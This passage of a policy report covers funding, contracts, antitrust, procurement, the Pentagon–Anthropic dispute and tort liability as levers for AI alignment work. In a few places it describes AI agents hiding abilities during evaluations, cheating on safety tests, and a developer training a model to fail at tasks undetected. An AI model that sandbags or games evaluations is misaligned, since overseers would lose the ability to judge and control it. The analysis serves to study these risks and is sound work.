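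The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) fund for alignment research is backed by the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and several companies with an interest in the results, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in thirteen. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average award was £450,000.

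UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the fund pays all eligible costs, such as salaries and software licences, usually monthly, after researchers report on their milestones. Acceptable results include things a funder can verify, such as papers, code, experiments and prototypes. A recipient that can't finish may have to return part of the money, but a well-run experiment with a disappointing result still counts as finished. The funders therefore bear the scientific risk, and recipients don't have to prove that they made a model more aligned.

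An institute scientist helps each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal but can't sit on the panel that assesses it. Recipients own what they invent, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others, which partly solves the public-goods problem.

By late 2026, the project had produced at least one theoretical result, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). The paper studies what a designer can achieve with an AI agent whose goals and abilities are both unknown. The agent can hide an ability during an evaluation, but it can't fake one it lacks. After the evaluation, the designer decides which actions to permit.

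In the simplest case that Bergemann and colleagues model, the usefulness of evaluations depends on whether more capable agents are better or worse aligned. If they are better aligned, the designer can do as well as if she knew everything about the agent. She gives more freedom to agents that demonstrate more ability, so a capable agent has no reason to hide it. If more capable agents are worse aligned, she wants to restrict them more, so they pretend to be weak. She then learns nothing useful from the evaluation, and her best option is to give every agent the same permissions. Paying for or relying on evaluation scores would be a mistake in this case. Bergemann and colleagues describe the paper as preliminary, and it contains no experiments on real models.

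*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is about a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. It received money from Australia's industry department, one of the Alignment Project's backers, but its acknowledgements don't mention the project. Most of the funded research had been running for well under a year, so a short list of results isn't evidence of failure.

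Continuity is a more immediate problem, because a university can't easily hire a researcher for three years with money from a fund that may not reopen. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. In October, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It didn't say how much, if any, would go to alignment grants.

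Private funding has since exceeded the project's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that aims to do alignment research at something closer to the developers' scale. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The foundation is paying for people and computers, and none of the announced conditions depends on a research result.

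### Whether outside money adds to the total

A fund can pay for alignment work without increasing the total amount done. In the running example, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm wants $69 million of alignment work and will pay for it if nobody else does. If a fund pays for $37 million of that work, the developer can cut its own budget to $32 million. The total is then still $69 million and the accident probability is still 5%, so the fund has only saved the developer $37 million.

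The fund would do better to pay a third of whatever the developer spends on alignment. Each dollar of work would then cost the developer only 67 cents, so the developer would increase total spending to $110 million. The fund's share would again be about $37 million, but the accident probability would fall to 3.3%. An auditor would need to check that the developer hasn't relabelled ordinary product work as alignment, since the fund would pay the developer 33 cents for every dollar relabelled.

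Outside research can also increase what developers achieve with each dollar they spend on alignment. If the increase is 25%, the developer that bears a fifth of the harm raises its budget slightly, to $73 million, and the accident probability falls to 4%. A developer that bears half the harm cuts its budget from $161 million to $147 million, because it can reach the level of safety it wants with less money. Its accident probability still falls, from 2% to 1.6%.

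OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders and developers are suited to different work. Developers have the strongest models and the computing power to experiment on them, while independent researchers can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans and would still be useful if today's training methods stopped working. If this division holds, grants for theory are unlikely to replace much of what developers already do. OpenAI also wrote that its contribution let the fund support more projects and didn't influence which ones it chose.

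That is a reasonable account of how the grant works, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have spent on its own alignment research without the grant. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable budget for each year. Staffing is another constraint, because Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit salaries but can't match the shares that developers offer. If it hires someone who would otherwise have done alignment research at a developer, the field gains less than the grant suggests, and less than it would if Resolution hired a mathematician from another field.

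### What developers promise their customers

Most customers accept a developer's standard terms and don't commission alignment work. These terms set how losses are divided if a model causes damage. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published business terms were broadly similar. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, usually in private.

Warranties, which are promises about a product's quality, are limited in these contracts. OpenAI has promised business customers that its services will largely match their documentation. Both companies otherwise disclaim responsibility for errors in a model's output and tell customers to check it before relying on it. A promise to match the documentation gives the developer a reason to invest in alignment only if the documentation describes safe behaviour precisely. It could also encourage the developer to write vaguer documentation.

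Both companies also offer customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal losses, mainly when a third party claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or another intellectual property right. This gives the companies a financial reason to stop models from reproducing protected text. The indemnity doesn't cover an agent that deletes a database or breaks into another company's systems. Customers, in turn, indemnify the developer against certain claims, such as those arising from their own data or from prohibited uses. OpenAI's customers also cover claims about the applications they build, so they may end up paying for a fault in the underlying model.

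The damage cap matters more than any of these terms. With some exceptions, it limits what the developer owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. The terms also exclude many indirect losses, such as lost profits. Suppose the $10 billion accident in the running example falls entirely on customers who paid the developer $500 million in the past year. With the cap, the developer owes at most $500 million, a 0.05 share of the harm. If it had nothing else to lose, it would spend nothing on alignment. A cap of three years' fees would raise its share to 0.15 and its alignment spending to $41 million.

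A developer with millions of customers can't judge how much each would lose from an error, so without a cap on its liability, it would charge everyone more or refuse risky customers. A customer that uses a chatbot to run a power station should probably bear more of the risk than one that uses it to draft emails. But the cap also limits liability for faults that only the developer could have found, and customers can do little to prevent those.

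In the European Union, a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about any breach without undue delay and allow the customer to audit how it handles the data. These duties give developers a reason to protect stored data. They don't require a developer to tell customers that a model has cheated on its safety tests, and an audit of data handling won't uncover the cheating.

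A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for terms tied to events that appear in computer logs. For example, the developer might pay ten times the usual cap if an agent, used as instructed, opened files outside its permitted folder. A court could verify this without deciding what alignment means. The term would still have the multitask problem, because it would reward the developer for preventing logged events but give the developer no additional reason to look for harm that the logs don't record.

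These contracts bind only the parties to the sale. A company that an agent attacks never agreed to a damage cap, so it can sue for its full losses if the law gives it a claim.

### Sharing the winnings

Some promises are made to rivals or the public instead of customers. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's promise to give good causes a substantial part of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI, but the clause could also make developers more careful.

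Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in the version where companies know each other's capabilities. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between companies, up to a maximum of 1. The clause has two further parameters:

- τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away.
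- d measures how much companies dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes. At 0, they value a donation as much as their own profit, and at 1, they consider it as bad as a disaster.

A company that loses the race now benefits from the winner's donations, so losing is less painful and companies have less reason to cut safety. The clause has the same effect on their choices as reducing enmity to

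e′ = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose enmity e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If d is 0.3 and the winner must give away half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.29 and safety rises to 0.68. If the winner must give away 68% of the prize, the leader takes full precautions. Its expected payoff is then 0.8, up from 0.4 without a clause, because the gain from avoiding disaster outweighs the loss from sharing the prize.

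The leader gains from some clause of this kind whenever d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety level without the clause. In the example, that limit is 0.71. A more dangerous race has a lower s, which raises the limit, so companies will accept a clause even if they care less about the causes. But a leader that would already take full precautions gains nothing and would refuse.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up profits while a rival keeps its own. They find that companies that sign early rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead, although the leader may want to renegotiate a smaller donation.

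This doesn't make the promise credible after the race. By then the winner has chosen its safety level, and keeping the money no longer puts it in danger. If rivals expect the winner to break the promise, the clause won't make them more careful. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

OpenAI's history shows that a company can drop a commitment to share profits before it comes due. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, long before any investor had reached the limit. The nonprofit kept a large stake, so it would still benefit from enormous profits, but it could no longer claim everything above a fixed level.

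### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to later agreements.

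If every developer made and kept this promise, the leader could take its time because the others would no longer be trying to overtake it. Their researchers and computers would also be available for safety work. The promise would end the competition, whereas a windfall clause only reduces what companies would gain by winning.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival is hard to enforce as worded. OpenAI itself decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and deciding yes on both would mean giving up its own business. Shareholders and employees with valuable stock would have a strong reason to argue that the rival wasn't quite safe enough. No rival has a contract that would let it demand OpenAI's help, and a court would probably treat the promise as a statement of intentions. A stronger version would name the rivals, let an independent panel decide when the condition had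 been met, and set out in advance who would receive what.

### Competition law

Agreements between rivals also have to be legal. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by three developers to delay their next models by six months looks much like a limit on output, even if they make it to prevent a disaster.

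Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978, an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for a privately agreed slowdown in AI is close to the one the Court rejected.

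Regulators also have reason to suspect agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969, the US government accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. In both cases, the agreement held back a safer product. A regulator would have to distinguish such agreements from an agreement to hold back a dangerous product, using information that comes mostly from the companies.

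European law has a more explicit exception. It permits a restrictive agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Developers could argue that a short delay to fix a specific, documented danger meets these conditions, but an open-ended limit on research would be much harder to defend.

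Narrower cooperation carries less legal risk. Developers can fund research together, warn each other about attacks and publish a common test for dangerous capabilities, as long as each still sets its own prices and release dates. They can also slow down separately after watching each other, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because collusion under US law requires an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public statements such as "we will wait if they wait" are riskier, since a regulator might treat them as an invitation to collude.

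The common rule that does so well in Gan's model is therefore easiest to adopt as a law. A developer that follows a legal speed limit hasn't made a private agreement, and US law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a limit. Companies could instead ask for a limited exemption to coordinate on safety under an authority's supervision. Either route requires a government that wants the industry to slow down.

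## Government purchasing rules

A government agency that buys AI can make alignment work a condition of the sale and put the same terms into many contracts at once. Proving that a model is aligned is as hard for an agency as for a private customer, but the agency often has a bigger budget and can sometimes shut a supplier out of a whole market. In 2026, the US Department of Defense tried to do this to Anthropic because the company would not lift two restrictions on the use of its models.

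### How a purchasing rule works

A purchasing rule can affect a supplier at five stages:

1. The agency writes a specification. It might ask for a coding agent that requests approval before it deletes files, and reject any bid without this feature.
2. It scores the remaining bids on price, quality and perhaps safety.
3. It runs acceptance tests before it pays.
4. It imposes duties that last as long as the contract, such as reporting incidents and giving notice before replacing the model with a new version.
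5. If the supplier breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract. In serious cases, it can exclude the supplier from future ones.

How much a supplier will pay for a better safety score depends on the scoring formula. Suppose safety is worth 10 points out of 100, and a bid loses half a point for every 1% by which its price exceeds the lowest bid. On a $200 million contract, raising the safety score from 5 to 10 then offsets a price increase of 10%, or $20 million. If safety were worth only 2 points, going from half marks to full marks would offset $4 million.

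### When a supplier will comply

A $200 million contract with a 20% profit margin earns the supplier $40 million before it pays for any special requirements. The contract therefore justifies spending at most $40 million on those requirements, net of whatever the work saves or earns the supplier elsewhere. If the supplier has to do the work before bidding and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the limit is about $13 million.

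In the running example, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm spends $69 million a year on alignment work. It would raise its spending to about $174 million for a one-year contract of this size. The net cost to the developer of the additional $105 million would be $40 million, because its own expected accident losses would fall by $65 million. The accident probability would fall from 5% to about 1.75%, and everyone else's expected loss would fall by $260 million. The agency would have to offer a contract worth about $405 million to get the developer to spend $230 million.

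All this assumes that the developer sells the same model to everyone. If it builds a separate version for the government, other buyers still get the old model and its risks. Anthropic, for example, has supplied national security agencies with dedicated models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. A separate version costs money to train and test, so a developer is most likely to make one when the government's requirements would put off other customers.

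### US federal rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for civilian agencies. It issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025 and a third that December.

The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it once it is in use, train the staff who operate it and make sure a person can intervene. If the agency can't see the model's code or training data, it has to test the model another way, such as by sending it questions and checking the answers. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver.

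M-25-22, which covers buying AI, directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and meet the requirements for high-impact uses. Suppliers may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. Agencies should also favour American AI products and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it did not govern the Pentagon's most sensitive purchases from Anthropic.

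The third memorandum, M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order on what he called "woke AI". Contracts for language models must require the model to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, and to be politically neutral. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card (a summary of what the model does and how it performed in tests), guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier didn't comply and didn't fix the problem in time, the supplier pays for removing the model.

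The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose and bar the AI from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer that had trained its model to refuse certain lawful requests would have to remove those refusals or sell the government a different version.

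### Europe and California

The European Union has voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which a group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against measures chosen in advance. The supplier must also keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A lighter version covers other systems.

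California's 2024 guidelines are less demanding. They require state agencies to assess the risk of generative AI before buying it, and bidders to disclose whether their products contain it and, if so, describe it on a standard form.

| Provision | Where it appears | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, monitoring and human control of high-impact uses | OMB, M-25-21 | Alignment |
| Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | OMB, M-26-04 | Alignment |
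| No built-in partisan judgments | OMB, M-26-04 | Political neutrality |
| No training on agency data without consent | OMB, M-25-22 | Privacy |
| American products, no dependence on one supplier | OMB, M-25-22 | Supply |
| Use for any lawful purpose | GSA's draft clause | The buyer's control |
| Risk management, robustness and human oversight | EU model clauses | Alignment |
| Disclosure of generative AI | California guidelines | Information for the buyer |

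The alignment provisions mostly concern whether a system does the agency's task properly, which is the part of alignment that customers already have the best reason to pay for. None sets a test for whether a model would deceive its operators or behave differently when it isn't being tested. The European clauses do more for outsiders, because suppliers must also look for risks to people who never use the system.

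The neutrality requirement is a useful precedent because it makes a supplier's payment depend on behaviour that comes from training, though it has little to do with preventing accidents. It also has a familiar weakness in that people disagree about which answers are neutral, and there is no standard test to settle the matter.

### The terms Anthropic refused

The fullest public record of the Pentagon dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputed the facts below.

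US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

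In autumn 2025, the Pentagon planned to put Claude on its new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, and stop the department and its partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

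Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

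### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from or otherwise manipulate covered technology |
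| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Lin had already suspended the first designation and the President's order in March. In August, she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law was aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and Michael had written the risk assessment himself while still negotiating with the company. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

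The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

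The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

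Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

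As long as the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that the limits should come from the law, not from a company's terms of service, because an elected government is accountable for military operations and a supplier isn't. Michael said Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to object to making such a call during an operation.

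The department also argued that it couldn't trust the model itself. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in July government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May. On this view, a developer that disagreed with the Pentagon could train a future model to fail at certain tasks, and tests might not detect this.

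Anthropic gave practical reasons for its two limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for AI, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

Anthropic also had a strong answer to the fear of sabotage. It can't change or switch off a model after delivery, and the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust, which the district court traced largely to the company's public statements. Government agencies also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a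 real fear of sabotage.

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" matters more for alignment work than what happens to one contract. Training a model to refuse certain requests is an ordinary alignment method, but a developer could also use it to impose its own policies on a customer. Under the majority's reading, such training can count as a supply chain risk even if the developer is open about it. Before applying that label, the Pentagon must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The appeals court accepted those findings in this case.

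### A buyer that wants fewer restrictions

The Pentagon needed a model that would reliably do what its operators intended, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. Officials had praised Claude's performance, but the department objected to Anthropic's limits on what those operators could ask for. The surveillance limit was meant partly to protect people who were not party to the sale. A large purchaser can therefore encourage work on direct alignment while discouraging work that protects third parties.

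Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier that keeps a restriction gives up sales if a competitor will drop it, and may not prevent the use it objects to. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to avoid the two restrictions if all the leading developers had shared them.

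The episode may also make companies less willing to voice objections publicly. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the district court that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government procurement, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico. A developer that keeps its objections private avoids this risk, but customers and the public then learn less about what its models can't safely do.

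### The government's share of revenue

The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the agreement would make up about 0.15% of its annual sales. At a 20% margin, the profit would be $20 million a year, a small incentive for a company of that size. Some federal sales bring in almost nothing. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the government for $1.

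The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. The company told the district court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If it lost $3 billion in sales at a 20% margin, it would lose $600 million in profit, or 30 times what the Pentagon agreement would earn in a year. Anthropic gave its revenue estimates while trying to win a lawsuit, and Lin's injunction prevented a full test of them. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

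A government that wanted more alignment work could use the same leverage by requiring every contractor to use only models that meet a safety standard, but it would need legal authority to do so. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. They also told the court that the first designation would not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, as described in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

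### What airbags and green buildings suggest

Government purchasing has helped spread safety equipment before. In the mid-1980s, the General Services Administration (GSA) ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, which few cars sold in the US had. The order gave Ford a guaranteed first customer, and the company soon offered the airbags to other buyers.

The order's effect is hard to determine because the government had also issued a rule in 1984 requiring car makers to start fitting automatic restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, from the 1987 model year. That rule gave Ford another reason to develop the technology. Federal researchers later estimated that frontal airbags reduce drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by nearly 30%, but that estimate does not measure the effect of the government's order.

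Better evidence that public purchasing changes private markets comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared Californian cities that required green construction for their own buildings with similar cities that didn't. In the cities with the requirement, private developers also sought green certification more often, and more local professionals trained in the standard, so the cities' spending created expertise that other customers could also use.

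Some of these conditions carry over to AI. A federal order could pay for better testing tools and train people to use them, and commercial customers could benefit from both. But in the earlier cases, buyers already had ways to check what they were buying. The GSA could check whether a car had an airbag, and engineers knew how to test one in a crash. Builders had a published standard and an outside body to certify their work.

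The airbag precedent therefore applies better to buying specific safety features than to buying an aligned model. An agency could order a coding agent that logs every file it opens and stops when a person tells it to. The agency could test both features before paying, and the developer could sell them to other customers. But the agency could not yet write a reliable acceptance test for whether the agent will stay within its instructions when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

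## Legal liability for harm

Nobody can yet write an acceptance test for an aligned model, but a court can make a developer pay after an accident without such a test. That prospect gives the developer a reason to protect everyone who could sue, including people who never bought anything from it. In the running example, liability raises the developer's share of the harm.

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which lets people sue over injuries even if they have no contract with whoever caused them. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

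### How expected damages change spending

Suppose strict liability applies and a court is certain to make the developer pay for the full $10 billion of harm. The developer's share is then 1, so it spends $230 million a year on alignment work, and the yearly accident probability is 1%. If a court has only a 50% chance of holding it liable, its share is 0.5, so it spends $161 million a year and the accident probability is 2%. Doubling the damages would restore a share of 1, because a 50% chance of paying $20 billion costs as much on average as a certain payment of $10 billion.

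Under negligence, the court also has to decide how much care was enough. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. In the example, each additional million spent on precautions passes this test, up to a total of $230 million. A developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, and the victims bear the remaining $100 million of expected harm.

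Negligence can preserve the incentive to take care better than strict liability does when victims often lose in court. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of paying damages if it is careless. Its cheapest careless option costs $261 million, made up of $161 million in spending and $100 million in expected damages. Meeting the standard of care costs $230 million, so the developer meets it.

| Chance that a liable developer pays in full | Spending and risk under strict liability | Spending and risk under negligence |
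|---|---|---|
| 100% | $230 million, 1% | $230 million, 1% |
| 50% | $161 million, 2% | $230 million, 1% |
| 20% | $69 million, 5% | $69 million, 5% |

Below a chance of about 37%, carelessness becomes cheaper than meeting the standard, and the advantage of negligence disappears.

### What a court must know

The negligence figures assume that the court knows what $230 million of alignment work achieves, but real courts know much less, so a court might instead ask what other developers do. If they all spend $69 million, a developer can escape liability by spending the same, and the risk stays at 5%. Courts may also overlook care that leaves no record, such as how seriously engineers took a strange test result.

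Under strict liability, the court has to determine only who caused the harm and how large it was. The developer decides which precautions are worth taking, and it usually knows more about them than a judge does.

Strict liability also affects which products a developer releases. Suppose a model would earn $300 million before safety costs and damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $230 million on safety and keeps $70 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it would lose $30 million and doesn't release the model. That is good if nobody else would have gained from the model, but bad if outsiders would have gained more than $30 million.

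In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because of these benefits to outsiders. Supporters of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentives in each conversation. A developer strictly liable for misuse would still have good reason to refuse a request for code that somebody could misuse, even when the user is probably harmless. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change this, and running it would take great expertise.

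Proving carelessness is expensive, so Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax that requirement when a model clearly malfunctions. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, for instance, the family could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

### Developers that can't pay

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do take too little care, because any damages above their assets cost them nothing. In the running example, a developer with $2 billion can pay for at most a fifth of the $10 billion of harm. A larger award can't raise its share above 0.2, so it spends $69 million and the risk is 5%. If it also has a 50% chance of winning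 in court, its share is 0.1 and it spends nothing.

The largest developers aren't judgment-proof for an accident of this size. But if a disaster caused $1 trillion of harm, even Anthropic's cash and short-term investments of about $132 billion would cover only 13% of it. Smaller developers and downstream firms could pay far less.

Companies can also limit their liability by keeping dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied the effect of a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to make some parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control. Governments can counter this by requiring companies to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the harm they might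 do.

### Proving the cause

An accident with an AI agent may involve the developer that trained the model, the firm that gave it access to a database and the user who wrote a vague instruction, and each can blame the others. National Law Review warns that responsibility can also be split when an outside company runs the developer's tests, as happened in some of the 2026 break-ins.

Victims in civil cases usually have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. This works poorly when a fault makes an existing kind of accident more common. Suppose 100 such accidents happen each year anyway, and a fault in a model adds 50. Nobody can tell which accidents the fault caused, so each of the 150 victims can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs. They all lose, and the developer pays nothing. If the fault added 150 accidents, the chance would be 60% for each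 of the 250 victims. They could all win, and the developer would pay for 100 accidents it didn't cause.

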